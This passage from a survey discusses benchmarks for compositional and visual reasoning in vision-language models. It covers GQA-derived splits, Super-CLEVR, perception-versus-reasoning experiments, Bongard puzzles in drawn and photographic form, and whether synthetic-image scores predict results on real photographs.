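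Newer tests on real images mostly reuse GQA and look for new pairs of words or objects instead of new programs. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) built one such dataset, GQA-MSCG, in *Multi-Sourced Compositional Generalization in Visual Question Answering*. They listed every pair formed from the words in GQA's training questions and the labelled objects in its training photographs, then chose 35,000 validation questions that contain at least one new pair made of familiar parts. A pair may be two words, two objects in the photograph, or one of each. CFR, a small network, scored 72.4%, and the larger vision-language models LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL scored 70.5% and 68.5%. All three scored 3 to 5 points lower on questions with all three kinds of new pair than on questions with only one kind.

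This is a weaker test than COVR because it counts two words as a pair whenever they occur in the same question, even if the answer doesn't depend on combining them. As with CLOSURE, vision-language models may also have seen the combinations before.

An earlier dataset, GQA-CCG, tests whether models that succeed on a complex combination also succeed on its simpler parts. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency of Compositional Generalization across Multiple Levels*, reason that a model that understands "golden dog" together with "white cat" should also understand "golden" together with "cat". They found that models with up to 37 billion parameters reached only about 40% on this measure. A score of 40% can still mean that a model answers most individual questions correctly. If a model has to get three linked questions right and answers each correctly 74% of the time, independently of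 the others, it will get all three right about 40% of the time.

In the most active line of work, models label photographs instead of answering questions. C-GQA, a dataset made from GQA, tests whether a model can name one attribute and one object in a photograph, such as "granite table". The training photographs cover 5,592 such pairs, and the test adds 923 pairs that never occur in training. In *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, Liu, Li and Niu (2026) built a system that estimates what an unseen pair looks like by analogy. For sliced bread, it adds the difference between sliced and fresh tomatoes to fresh bread. It scored 45.9% on seen pairs and 42.8% on unseen ones, though no single setting of the system achieved both. The unseen score fell to 11.0% when the system had to consider all 278,362 possible pairs of C-GQA's attributes and objects.

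The small gap between seen and unseen pairs agrees with COVR's result for pairs of names. *Progressive Reasoning with Primitive Correction for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B, without the paper's training on C-GQA, scored 21.8% on seen pairs and 18.9% on unseen ones. The distinction should mean little for a model that has not trained on the dataset, so the unseen pairs are probably slightly harder in themselves. After the training, the scores were 24.2% and 22.7%, so performance improved at least as much on unseen pairs as on seen ones.

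As in GQA, strict labels explain part of the low scores on both kinds of pair. For example, the answer "large tree" counts as wrong when the label is "tall tree".

Similar splits exist for video. *Prompt-Guided Primitive Alignment for Compositional Temporal Grounding* (2026) uses two of them, Charades-CG and ActivityNet-CG, in which a model must find the moment a sentence describes. They have 3,442 and 12,028 test sentences with new combinations of familiar words.

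Developers commonly build a vision-language model by joining a vision model to a language model and training the two on paired images and text. Testers can still withhold a concept at this stage by leaving it out of the pairs. When Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, the joined model failed to recognise the concept, although both of its parts had learned it. They withheld single concepts, but the same method could withhold combinations.

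Other researchers have returned to rendered images for the control they need. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that its simple synthetic images help reduce accidental correlations and test precise structures. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) generates scenes in the style of three richer datasets related to CLEVR. It reserves 20% of the combinations of object properties for testing and trains models on smaller and smaller shares of the rest, which requires knowing every object in every training image.

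## When models fail on complex images, is seeing or reasoning to blame?

Zhu and colleagues could tell misread photographs from other errors on COVR because their system produced a scene graph, which they could replace with the correct one. Most models go straight from the image and question to an answer, with no scene graph to replace, so a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell whether the model needs better perception or better reasoning.

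Comparing a model's scores on CLEVR and GQA also does not show whether seeing or reasoning is to blame, because the two benchmarks differ in many ways. Researchers have therefore changed one property of a test at a time, or given a model a correct description of the picture to see which errors remain.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces CLEVR's cubes, spheres and cylinders with 21 computer models of cars, motorbikes, aeroplanes, buses and bicycles. A vehicle's parts can differ from its body, so a blue car may have a red wheel. The generator otherwise works much as CLEVR's does. Each version of the dataset has 30,000 images, with 20 questions per image.

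The versions differ in four factors:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Visual complexity | Whole vehicles vary in size, colour and material; three parts of each vehicle also vary; vehicles and parts also have textures, such as stripes |
| Question redundancy | No unnecessary words; some unnecessary attributes; every attribute and relation that applies |
| Concept frequency | All shapes, colours and materials equally common; slightly uneven; very uneven |
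| Pairing of shape and colour | Random; different colours for similar shapes, such as trucks and sedans; different colours for different categories, such as cars and aeroplanes |

The three levels of visual complexity use the same layouts and questions, so only the appearance of the objects changes. Varying redundancy changes only the questions. If a picture has one bus, "What color is the large bus behind the cyan car?" gives more detail than a model needs to identify it, as people's descriptions often do.

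Li and colleagues varied concept frequency by making the *i*-th most common shape, colour or material appear in proportion to *a*⁻ⁱ. All are equally common if *a* is 1. They used 1.3 for the slightly uneven version and 2 for the very uneven one. With eight colours, an *a* of 2 makes the most common colour 128 times as frequent as the rarest. They kept sizes balanced because small objects are harder to recognise.

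Li and colleagues compared two single networks, FiLM and MDETR, with three modular systems that run a question's program step by step. NSCL, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, learns its own representation of each concept, such as "red", from the answers. NS-VQA runs the program on a scene graph. P-NSVQA, which they designed, adds probabilities to NS-VQA.

Suppose a picture contains one bus, and NS-VQA's detector gives it a 45% chance of being a bus and a 55% chance of being a truck. NS-VQA labels it a truck, so it finds no bus. P-NSVQA keeps both possibilities, multiplies the probabilities across the steps of the program, and chooses the object most likely to fit the whole question.

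The researchers trained each system on one version and tested it on others. If accuracy was *a* on the version used for training and *b* on another, the loss was (*a* − *b*) / *a*. The table gives the average losses, though the formula for concept frequency is slightly different.

| System | Accuracy on the standard version | Loss: visual complexity | Loss: redundancy | Loss: frequency | Loss: pairing |
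|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 53.3% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 28.5% | 9.0% |
| MDETR | 82.4% | 9.8% | 19.1% | 36.3% | 9.5% |
| NSCL | 89.1% | 15.6% | 0.9% | 37.4% | 15.4% |
| NS-VQA | 92.8% | 17.5% | 1.7% | 20.9% | 11.4% |
| P-NSVQA | 95.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 7.0% |

The modular systems lost little accuracy when the redundancy of the questions changed. MDETR, by contrast, scored 90.4% when it trained and tested on questions full of unnecessary detail, but 66.3% when the test questions had none. It had probably learned to find objects from many overlapping clues. In a modular system, the word "large" in "the large bus" is a separate step, so removing it changes nothing if the picture has only one bus.

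FiLM and MDETR lost less accuracy than NS-VQA when visual complexity rose. After training on the simplest vehicles, MDETR fell from 93.4% to 79.7% on the textured ones, while NS-VQA fell from 95.2% to 73.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that NS-VQA's simple modules process visual signals less well than a large single network. However, FiLM's accuracy was low to begin with, and P-NSVQA was the most accurate system in all nine combinations of training and test complexity.

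P-NSVQA had the smallest average loss on redundancy, frequency and pairing. Its win on redundancy is weak evidence, because it led NSCL by only 0.08 points and the researchers ran most of the experiments only once. The win on frequency is much clearer. After training on the very uneven version of the dataset, P-NSVQA scored 82.7% on the rare concepts, while MDETR scored 60.9%.

The pairing results may partly measure the effect of texture. A system trained on random pairings has seen every colour on every shape, so skewed pairings should barely lower its accuracy. Yet NS-VQA fell from 92.8% to about 78% on both skewed versions, close to the 79.7% it scored on textured images after training on untextured ones. The other four systems' scores on the skewed pairings were within a point of their scores on textured images. A likely explanation is that the skewed versions had textures and the random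 version did not.

### Granting perfect sight on GQA

Testers cannot change what a real photograph shows, but GQA's scene graphs let them simulate perfect vision in a model. In *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020) used these graphs to test how well logic alone could answer GQA's questions. Their system turns a GQA program into a logical formula and evaluates it with probabilities. It learns only to recognise objects, attributes and relations.

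Suppose the question is "Is there a wooden chair?" and the picture has two objects. The first is a chair with probability 0.9 and wooden with probability 0.8, which gives 0.72 for "wooden chair". The second has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, which give 0.10. The probability that at least one is a wooden chair is

1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.75,

so the system answers "yes".

Amizadeh and colleagues' system answered 96% of GQA's validation questions correctly when given the true scene graphs and programs. They inspected the rest and found mistakes in the graph or the program in almost all of them. When the system worked from an ordinary object detector's output, it scored 51.9% on a different set of GQA questions. It used the same logic in both cases, so most of the difference must come from perception. Understanding the questions was a minor problem, since replacing the true programs with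 a learned translator's output lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

They then used this system to sort the test questions, calling a question easy if logic could get the right answer from the detector's output and hard if it could not. MAC and LXMERT received the same output.

| System | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 55.4% | 76.3% | 30.5% |
| LXMERT | 61.1% | 82.1% | 38.4% |

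About half of the questions were easy, so by these figures roughly a quarter of LXMERT's errors were on easy questions. The detector had supplied enough information to answer those, except for some yes/no questions that the logical system may have got right by luck.

Amizadeh and colleagues attribute success on the hard questions to reasoning, because the model has to make up for missing visual information. If a detector misses that a chair is broken, a model that reasons well can still answer "What is behind the broken wooden chair?" by picking the only chair in the room. But a model can also answer a hard question by giving the usual answer. On the hard yes/no questions, LXMERT scored 63.0%, only 13 points above random guessing.

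Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021), in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, define reasoning almost the other way round, as the opposite of exploiting such patterns. They suspected that models guess because their vision is poor. If the detector often misses the object that a question is about, the model cannot find the answer by reasoning during training, and learning the common answers is the easiest way to improve its score.

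To test this, they trained two copies of a small version of LXMERT. One received a detector's output, and the other, the "oracle", received the objects that people had annotated. On GQA's validation questions, the oracle scored 91.5% and the copy with the detector scored 61.7%. As in the earlier GQA-OOD study, the oracle's accuracy also depended far less on how rare the answer was. The annotations again inflate the oracle's score, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

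Next, Kervadec and colleagues tried to transfer what the oracle had learned. When they replaced the true labels with the detector's, without further training, the oracle scored 58.8%. Its reasoning had not changed, so the 33-point drop came from the labels. After further training on the detector's full output, it reached 66.3%, almost five points above the ordinary copy.

A model trained on accurate visual input therefore keeps some of the benefit when that input gets worse. It is doubtful that the model also guesses less. On GQA-OOD, this training raised accuracy on rare answers from 42.9% to 48.5% and on frequent ones from 49.5% to 55.5%, so the gap between them did not shrink. When the models with and without this training were both also pretrained on large amounts of images and text, the benefit on GQA was only one point.

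### The same test for vision-language models

A vision-language model contains a language model, so a tester can describe the scene in words and leave out the image. Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan (2024), in *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models*, compared an early model, BLIP-2, with the language model inside it, Flan-T5. On GQA, Flan-T5 scored 78.7% from descriptions, and BLIP-2 scored 56.8% from the photographs. The gap was 6 or 7 points on CLEVR and 17 or 18 on PTR, a synthetic dataset of furniture with many parts. Nagar and colleagues suggest that the more complex objects in PTR gave the vision component more chances to make mistakes.

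Newer models still lose accuracy because they perceive images poorly, especially when the relevant object is small. *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B on V-Star, a benchmark about small details in large photographs. The model's accuracy rose from 81.7% to 90.6% when the researchers marked the relevant objects and supplied enlarged crops of them.

Reading an image perfectly helps much less when the task requires combining many facts. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, colour and compatibility with other items. The model had to choose a set that met every condition, such as a budget. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but chose a valid set for only 19.75% of the grids with eight cards. This rose to 33.50% when Dai and colleagues supplied the same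 facts as text. They also tested whether models lost track of the cards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked out the right items 97.5% of the time when the prompt described them, but chose a valid set itself only 12.25% of the time.

The strongest recent models make fewer such errors but still make some. For *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to describe a visual puzzle and then solve it. Even when another model judged the description correct, the strongest models got about 9–12% of the answers wrong. Giving the models descriptions that people had checked improved accuracy but did not eliminate the errors.

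The balance between seeing and reasoning errors also depends on the model. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of correcting the errors that each of four models made on 17 benchmarks. One gave the model a stronger model's description of the image, and the other had a stronger model reason from the original model's description. On MME, a general benchmark, better reasoning corrected more errors for two Qwen models, while better descriptions corrected far more for Gemma-3-27B. On MathVista, which is meant to test mathematical reasoning, better descriptions corrected more errors for all four models.

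That comparison somewhat favours perception as the explanation. Yang and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any attempt succeeded, and they allowed four attempts per question with the better descriptions but two with the stronger reasoners. Both methods also repaired some of the same questions, so the two shares do not divide the errors into separate groups.

### Seeing without using

A model can also see the evidence, be able to reason about it, and still answer from habit. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, tested for this with edited pictures, such as animals with an extra leg. They asked models to count the legs and to draw a box around each one. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right count for 4.2% of the pictures. In another 26.5%, it drew the right number of boxes but gave a wrong count. For most of the rest, the boxes were wrong too, so misperception was still the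 more common problem.

When the researchers put the model's own boxes into the prompt before asking the question, its accuracy on detailed versions of the images rose from 8.1% to 29.8%. The boxes contained only information the model had already produced. InternVL3.5-8B, whose boxes were mostly wrong, did not benefit.

Ding and colleagues also found that the kind of help that works depends on the task. On V-Star, giving Qwen3-VL-8B a more detailed version of each image raised its accuracy from 59.2% to 82.7%, while step-by-step reasoning left it at 58.1%. On geometry problems the pattern reversed, and accuracy was 56.2% with more detail and 72.5% with step-by-step reasoning. These contrasts are better evidence that seeing and reasoning differ than a single score with perfect sight, because they show that the two improve with different kinds of help.

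### Can seeing and reasoning be separated at all?

*Neural-Symbolic VQA*, which introduced NS-VQA, describes human reasoning as "not necessarily interwoven with visual perception". People can reason with their eyes closed, but an experiment that separates the two has to decide what counts as perception and what counts as reasoning, and the result depends on that decision.

A scene description often states conclusions that a model would otherwise have to work out. The CLEVR descriptions that Nagar and colleagues used listed which objects stood to the right of each object, so a model could look up the answer to a spatial question. The sentences that Ding and colleagues substituted for the edited pictures stated the number of legs, so Qwen3-VL-8B's score of 100% on them shows little beyond an ability to read. The oracle of Kervadec and colleagues is a fairer test in this respect, because it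 received the objects but had to work out the relations between them.

Counting errors show how arbitrary the line between seeing and reasoning can be. In *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model scored only 68.0% even when people cropped each image to show the target clearly. In one crop, it counted three orange structures where there were four. The paper treats this as a limit of the underlying model's recognition and reasoning. Ding and colleagues would have called it an error of sight if the model had drawn three boxes.

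Converting a picture into text also changes the reasoning required. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that people find a coloured grid puzzle far harder when they see it as rows of numbers. Models can also do worse with text. When Dai and colleagues asked models for the cheapest route through a network of 16 links, Qwen2.5-VL-3B found it 39% of the time from pictures and 27.75% of the time from text. Since the score fell, the switch to text must have done more than remove the difficulty of seeing.

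The share of failures attributed to perception also depends on how errors are classified. Wang and colleagues read models' written reasoning on such puzzles and traced about 80% of the failures to perception. But they classified each failure by the earliest step that went wrong, so misreading a shape and then reasoning badly counted only as a failure of perception. Counts of wrong answers also leave out cases where a model misreads a picture but still answers correctly, which *Do You See Me* (2025) reports for several models.

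These objections weaken statements such as "80% of errors are perceptual" more than they weaken the experiments. If accuracy rises by nine points when a model receives enlarged crops, a developer learns how much improved cropping might help, whether the fault lies in perception or reasoning. Yang and colleagues describe their results in terms of how much each repair could recover, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a model's description may not be what it reasoned from.

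Systems such as NS-VQA strictly separate vision from reasoning, because only a scene graph passes from one to the other. This separation lowered NS-VQA's accuracy in Super-CLEVR. P-NSVQA did better by passing on the vision component's uncertainty, so that later steps of the program could override its first guess about what was in the image.

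## Do results on synthetic images predict results on photographs?

A developer who finds that a model confuses left and right among rendered cubes usually wants to know whether it will make the same mistake on photographs. Comparing the model's scores on CLEVR and GQA cannot answer this, because the two benchmarks differ in much more than their images.

Bongard problems show how misleading comparisons between synthetic images and photographs can be. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, published these puzzles in the late 1960s. Each has six pictures on the left that share a property and six on the right that lack it, and the solver must state the rule in words. His pictures are black-and-white drawings of simple shapes, with rules such as one line on the left and two on the right. Later researchers made puzzles in the same format from photographs. In *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal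 Large Language Models*, Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025) report that GPT-4o solved 17 of 100 drawn puzzles and 40 of 100 from a photographic collection called Bongard-OpenWorld.

The drawings alone may not explain the difference, because the puzzles also test different concepts. The rule of one Bongard-OpenWorld puzzle is "the top of a snow-covered mountain", which a model can find by recognising what the photographs show, while a drawn puzzle may depend on whether shapes are convex. For this reason, Małkiński and colleagues conclude that comparing the two scores directly is not meaningful.

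### The same rules in drawings and photographs

To keep the concepts the same, they looked for photographs that express the rules of the drawn puzzles. They called the result Bongard-RWR, for "real-world representations". For each of the first 100 drawn puzzles, their program worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o turned the rule into ten pairs of descriptions of real scenes, one description for each side.
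2. The program downloaded 15 pictures for each description from Pexels, a stock-photo site.
3. GPT-4o kept the pictures that showed the rule properly and could not pass for the other side.
4. The program stopped once three pairs of descriptions had two good pictures for each side, which gave the six pictures that a side needs.

Using three descriptions made it less likely that all the pictures on one side would show the same kind of object and give the puzzle a trivial answer.

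The program produced 50 puzzles, but many did not show their rules well. The researchers dropped 14, chose better pictures for 24 and kept 12 as they were. They then made 24 more by hand, seven of them by building and photographing small scenes, for a total of 60.

Eight models from 2024 tried the puzzles in several ways. In one, the model saw the whole puzzle as a single image. In another, it described each picture separately and then worked out the rule from its own descriptions. Four commercial models judged whether each answer matched the rule, and two votes were enough for an answer to count as correct.

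| Model | Drawings, whole puzzle | Photographs, whole puzzle | Drawings, described first | Photographs, described first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 8.3% | 17% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6% | 1.7% | 15% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 5.0% | 21% | 11.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 1.7% | 19% | 21.7% |
| Pixtral 12B | 1% | 1.7% | 4% | 1.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
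| InternVL2-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Thirty people who tried the photographic puzzles solved 65% of them on average. The weakest participant solved 23 of the 60, about as many as all eight models solved between them.

Małkiński and colleagues conclude that the models do poorly on Bongard's puzzles because of a general limit in abstract reasoning, not because of the drawings. The main step in this argument holds up. The four commercial models solved 32–57% of the Bongard-OpenWorld puzzles when they described the pictures first. If unfamiliar drawings had been their main obstacle, their scores on Bongard-RWR should have risen towards that level, but they mostly fell.

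The experiment cannot rule out that drawings cause difficulty, because photographs cause difficulties of their own. In an easier version of the task, where models only had to sort two new pictures onto the correct sides, Phi-3.5-Vision solved 15 more puzzles when the researchers removed the colour from the photographs, and InternVL2-8B solved 13 more when they cropped the photographs to squares. Replacing a drawing with a photograph could therefore remove one obstacle and add another, leaving the score about the same. The answer format also matters, since InternVL2-8B did better on the photographs (25%) than on the drawings (16%) when it had to choose the rule from 16 options.

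The comparison is also small, and each photographic puzzle changes a model's score by 1.7 percentage points. Some of the 100 drawn puzzles use rules that have no photographic version. The open models score so close to zero on both sets that we can learn little about either from their results.

*Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) is a larger follow-up, but it does not address the comparison with drawings. A model described the photographs in 54 of the 60 puzzles, a language model wrote 15 variations of each description, and new pictures were generated from these. Two people reviewed every picture and discarded 30.2%. The rest were used to make 5,400 puzzles. The best of four open models, InternVL2.5-78B, chose the right rule from two options 91% of the time and from 16 options 57% of the time. But when the models had to put a new picture on the correct side, they scored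 48–50%, no better than guessing.

Pawlonka and colleagues also checked whether their generated pictures could replace photographs. They made thousands of smaller puzzles from the original photographs, with two or three pictures on each side, and similar puzzles from the generated pictures. As the number of answer options rose, the models' accuracy fell similarly on both sets. This is a weak test, because extra options make almost any multiple-choice question harder.

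### When synthetic scenes are harder

Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, found that models generally did worse on synthetic scenes than on photographs. Their benchmark, Common-O, shows a model two scenes of three to seven objects each and asks which objects from a list appear in both. An answer is correct only if it names exactly the right set. Of the roughly 10,500 examples, 45% use photographs that the researchers took of objects on simple backgrounds. The other 55% use scenes made in Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, with digital models of real objects. The best model tested, GPT-4o, scored 35%.

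Ross and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The synthetic scenes may be more varied, with backgrounds such as green marble and aluminium, and unusual relative sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. The scenes may also look unlike the models' training images. Earlier exposure to the test images cannot explain the gap, because the photographs were as new as the rendered scenes.

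Unrealistic sizes would be easier for a tester to avoid than an unfamiliar look. The duck is giant because the benchmark's makers scaled the objects to a common maximum size, and they could have rendered it at its true size. Common-O cannot separate the two explanations because its photographs and rendered scenes do not show the same arrangements of objects.

The gap also varied by model and was small for those with low overall scores, probably because their accuracy on photographs was already too low to fall much further on synthetic images. On Common-O Complex, a harder set with eight to 16 objects per scene, no model scored above about 1%. All of those scenes are synthetic, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the extra objects and how much from the rendering.

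*BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of cultural knowledge, gives better evidence about the look of the images. It compared models on real pictures that people had found on the web and on synthetic ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash Image and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. On average, accuracy was 21.3 points lower on the older generator's pictures than on the real ones, but only 1.7 points lower on the newer generator's. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, for example, scored 78% on the real pictures, 55% on the older synthetic ones and 76% on the newer ones. A gap between synthetic and real images may therefore reflect faults in a particular set of pictures that better tools would remove.

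The content of the images may explain why Bongard-RWR and Common-O appear to give opposite results. Bongard's drawings show a few shapes on a blank background, and the photographs that replaced them add colour, objects and clutter unrelated to the rule. In Common-O, the rendered scenes have strange backgrounds, while the photographs have plain ones. In both cases, the more distracting images were usually harder, whether they were photographed or rendered.

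### Training on synthetic images, testing on photographs

Another way to compare synthetic images with photographs is to train a model on one and test it on the other. Hudson and Manning did this kind of test with GQA and VQA, but both datasets use photographs. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) trained models on extremely simple synthetic images and tested them on photographs from COCO. The models had to name which of nine regions of the image an object was in, such as "top left" or "center right".

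Each training image showed one coloured shape on a black background. The researchers generated every combination of the chosen shapes, colours, sizes and 81 positions, so no region was more common than another. They trained the models on 1,296 of these images. The synthetic test used combinations of colour and shape that the training set did not contain. The photographic test had 8,548 questions, each about an object that was the only one of its kind in the picture. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on 1,296 photographs, balanced by position and type of object.

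| Model | Synthetic test, before | Photographs, before | Synthetic test, after synthetic training | Photographs, after synthetic training | Photographs, after training on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67% | 45% | 100% | 65% | 64% |
| Molmo | 62% | 37% | 96% | 58% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL | 61% | 39% | 99% | 60% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42% | 30% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| CLIP | 12% | 22% | 100% | 22% | 36% |

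Four of the five models improved on photographs by 13 to 21 points after training only on images of shapes on black backgrounds. The fifth, CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions and cannot write answers, did not improve. Rizzoli and colleagues emphasise that the synthetic training beat training on the full set of 161,000 COCO questions. This is a poor comparison because something went wrong with the training on the full set, after which LLaVA-NeXT produced empty answers and Molmo often produced invalid ones. The balanced photographs are a fairer comparison, and training on them worked about as well on average as training on the synthetic images, with large differences between models.

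The improvement may be modest. About 130 synthetic images were enough to produce most of it. Before training, the models tended to label objects in the middle row "top" or "bottom", and the largest gains came where they had been most biased. This suggests that the models could already locate the objects and that training mainly taught them where the borders between the nine regions lie.

Making synthetic training images more like photographs by adding clutter had mixed effects. COCO photographs contain seven objects on average, so the researchers added three or five distractors to each synthetic scene. With three distractors, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on photographs rose from 42% to 54%, but LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 65% to 60%.

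#### Broader training sets

*VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of skills than object position. The researchers generated 10,000 images with questions about ten perceptual skills, such as depth order and viewpoint. GPT-5.2 wrote each question, its answer and a description of a suitable picture. An image generator made the picture, and Gemini 3 Pro checked that it matched the answer. The researchers then trained three models on these images and questions and tested them on existing benchmarks.

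| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MiMo-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench-3D (depth and distance) | 66.0% → 76.5% | 72.3% → 83.7% | 74.4% → 75.3% |
| RealWorldQA (real scenes) | 65.0% → 66.9% | 65.9% → 67.5% | 63.0% → 64.6% |
| MMMU (expert knowledge) | 48.0% → 47.1% | 49.4% → 52.3% | 40.1% → 40.7% |
| OCRBench (text in images) | 82.7% → 82.4% | 83.3% → 82.9% | 75.4% → 75.2% |
| MMBench (general) | 75.8% → 76.1% | 50.5% → 81.6% | 66.6% → 73.8% |

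All three models improved on the perceptual benchmarks, though by very different amounts, while their ability to read text hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the training had improved the skills it targeted, but MiMo-VL's 31-point gain on MMBench does not fit the pattern. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better perception supported the model's wider abilities. A more likely explanation is that the training taught the model to answer in the format the scoring program requires, which could also account for some of the gains on the perceptual benchmarks.

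They also found that a mixture of 2,000 synthetic and 2,000 natural examples improved perception more than 4,000 natural examples did. But the natural examples came from a general collection, while the synthetic ones targeted the skills in the test, so the advantage may come from the choice of questions as much as from the images.

*Synthetic Physics as Supervision* describes a similar experiment, in which Qwen3-VL-30B was trained on 14,597 simulated scenes of moving solids and fluids, with answers taken directly from the simulator. The training raised its score on PhysBench, a test of physical reasoning, from 40.7% to 47.6%, and accuracy improved on 27 of the 39 kinds of question. The gains depended on how physically accurate the scenes were, which is evidence that the model learned something from their content as well as the answer format.

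The training and test sets differed more in *FlowBench* (2026). Its simulated training scenes show movement through rooms, while its real recordings show objects on tabletops, and the questions differ in length and type. Models trained on the simulated scenes still gained 16.9 to 25.0 points on the real recordings. The researchers attribute the gain to a genuine increase in ability, and these differences make familiarity with the questions a less likely explanation.

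#### What transfer proves about a test

When training on synthetic images improves performance on photographs, the two tasks must share something, which could be a visual skill, the meaning of a phrase such as "center left" or only the form of the answer. But this improvement does not show that a model's score on the synthetic test predicts its score on photographs.

Before training, Rizzoli and colleagues' synthetic test ranked the five models in almost the same order as the photographs did, swapping only Molmo and Qwen2-VL, which were within two points of each other on both tests. After training, all five scored 96–100% on the synthetic test, while their accuracy on photographs ranged from 22% to 65%. Judged by the synthetic scores alone, CLIP would seem to have learned the task as well as LLaVA-OneVision.

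So the synthetic test was a useful measure until the models trained on images of the same kind. This matters for older results on CLEVR, because almost all the systems that scored above 95% had trained on its images. Vision-language models that have not trained on CLEVR are closer to the cases in the first two columns of the table.

### Do the two kinds of test rank models alike?

A tester can check whether a synthetic test predicts results on photographs by giving both tests to many models and comparing the scores. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) sets the minimum standard that the synthetic benchmark must rank the models in the same order, though it need not reproduce their exact scores. A benchmark of city scenes met this standard in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026). All the models had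 lower agreement scores on 50 photorealistic synthetic scenes than on 50 photographs, but their ranking was the same.

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For *n* models, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings.

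In the Bongard results, for example, when the models described the pictures first, their order on the drawings was Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Pixtral, Phi, LLaVA, InternVL2. On the photographs, it was Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, GPT-4 Turbo, Pixtral, with the other three tied at zero and sharing seventh place. The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 48/504, or about 0.90. Much of this agreement comes from the gap between the commercial models and the open ones. Among the four commercial models alone, ρ is only 0.40.

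#### Simulated and real video

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *SYNCR*, compared how 17 open models ranked on simulated and real video. Their benchmark has 4,000 questions, each about two to four simulated videos, such as which of several colliding objects moved fastest. They also tested the models on two parts of MVU-Eval, a benchmark of real footage. The models' rankings on SYNCR had a correlation of 0.86 with their rankings on the temporal reasoning part and 0.92 with those on the comparison part.

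Larger models tend to do better on most tests, which could produce a high correlation between any two benchmarks. When Ghazanfari and colleagues controlled for each model's number of parameters, the correlations fell only to 0.78 and 0.87. They still warn that a general ability to understand video could explain the agreement, so it does not prove that both benchmarks measure reasoning across several videos.

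The scores themselves did not carry over to real footage. The 17 models scored 23.8–37.5% on the simulated videos, where guessing would give about 24%, and 14.0–70.5% on temporal reasoning in real videos. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was barely above guessing on the simulated videos (26.7%) but scored 55.0% and 61.5% on the two real tests. Ghazanfari and colleagues argue that a model that fails on clear, simulated objects will inevitably fail on real footage. Qwen's result does not refute the claim, since the real tests asked different and perhaps easier questions, but it is a reason to doubt "inevitably". Another is that a simulated scene may be unfamiliar to a model, as noted earlier.

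Individual models could also move several places. InternVL3.5-38B came second on the simulated videos but tied for eighth on temporal reasoning in real ones.

#### Matching questions about rendered and real photographs

Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026), in *RealityBench*, compared rankings on the same kinds of question in rendered and real form, and know of no earlier study that had done this for vision-language models. They rendered scenes of rooftop solar installation and car repair, including the blur, noise and distortion of a phone camera. For three questions, they also had real photographs:

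- 133 tape-measure readings from 84 photographs of everyday objects;
- 117 photographs of cars, with the question of which side is visible;
- 63 photographs of damaged cars, with the question of how severe the damage is.

Across 22 models, the rank correlations between the rendered and real versions ranged from 0.63, for the severity of damage, to 0.79. The order of difficulty also carried over, with reading a tape measure hardest on both kinds of image and naming the visible side of a car easiest.

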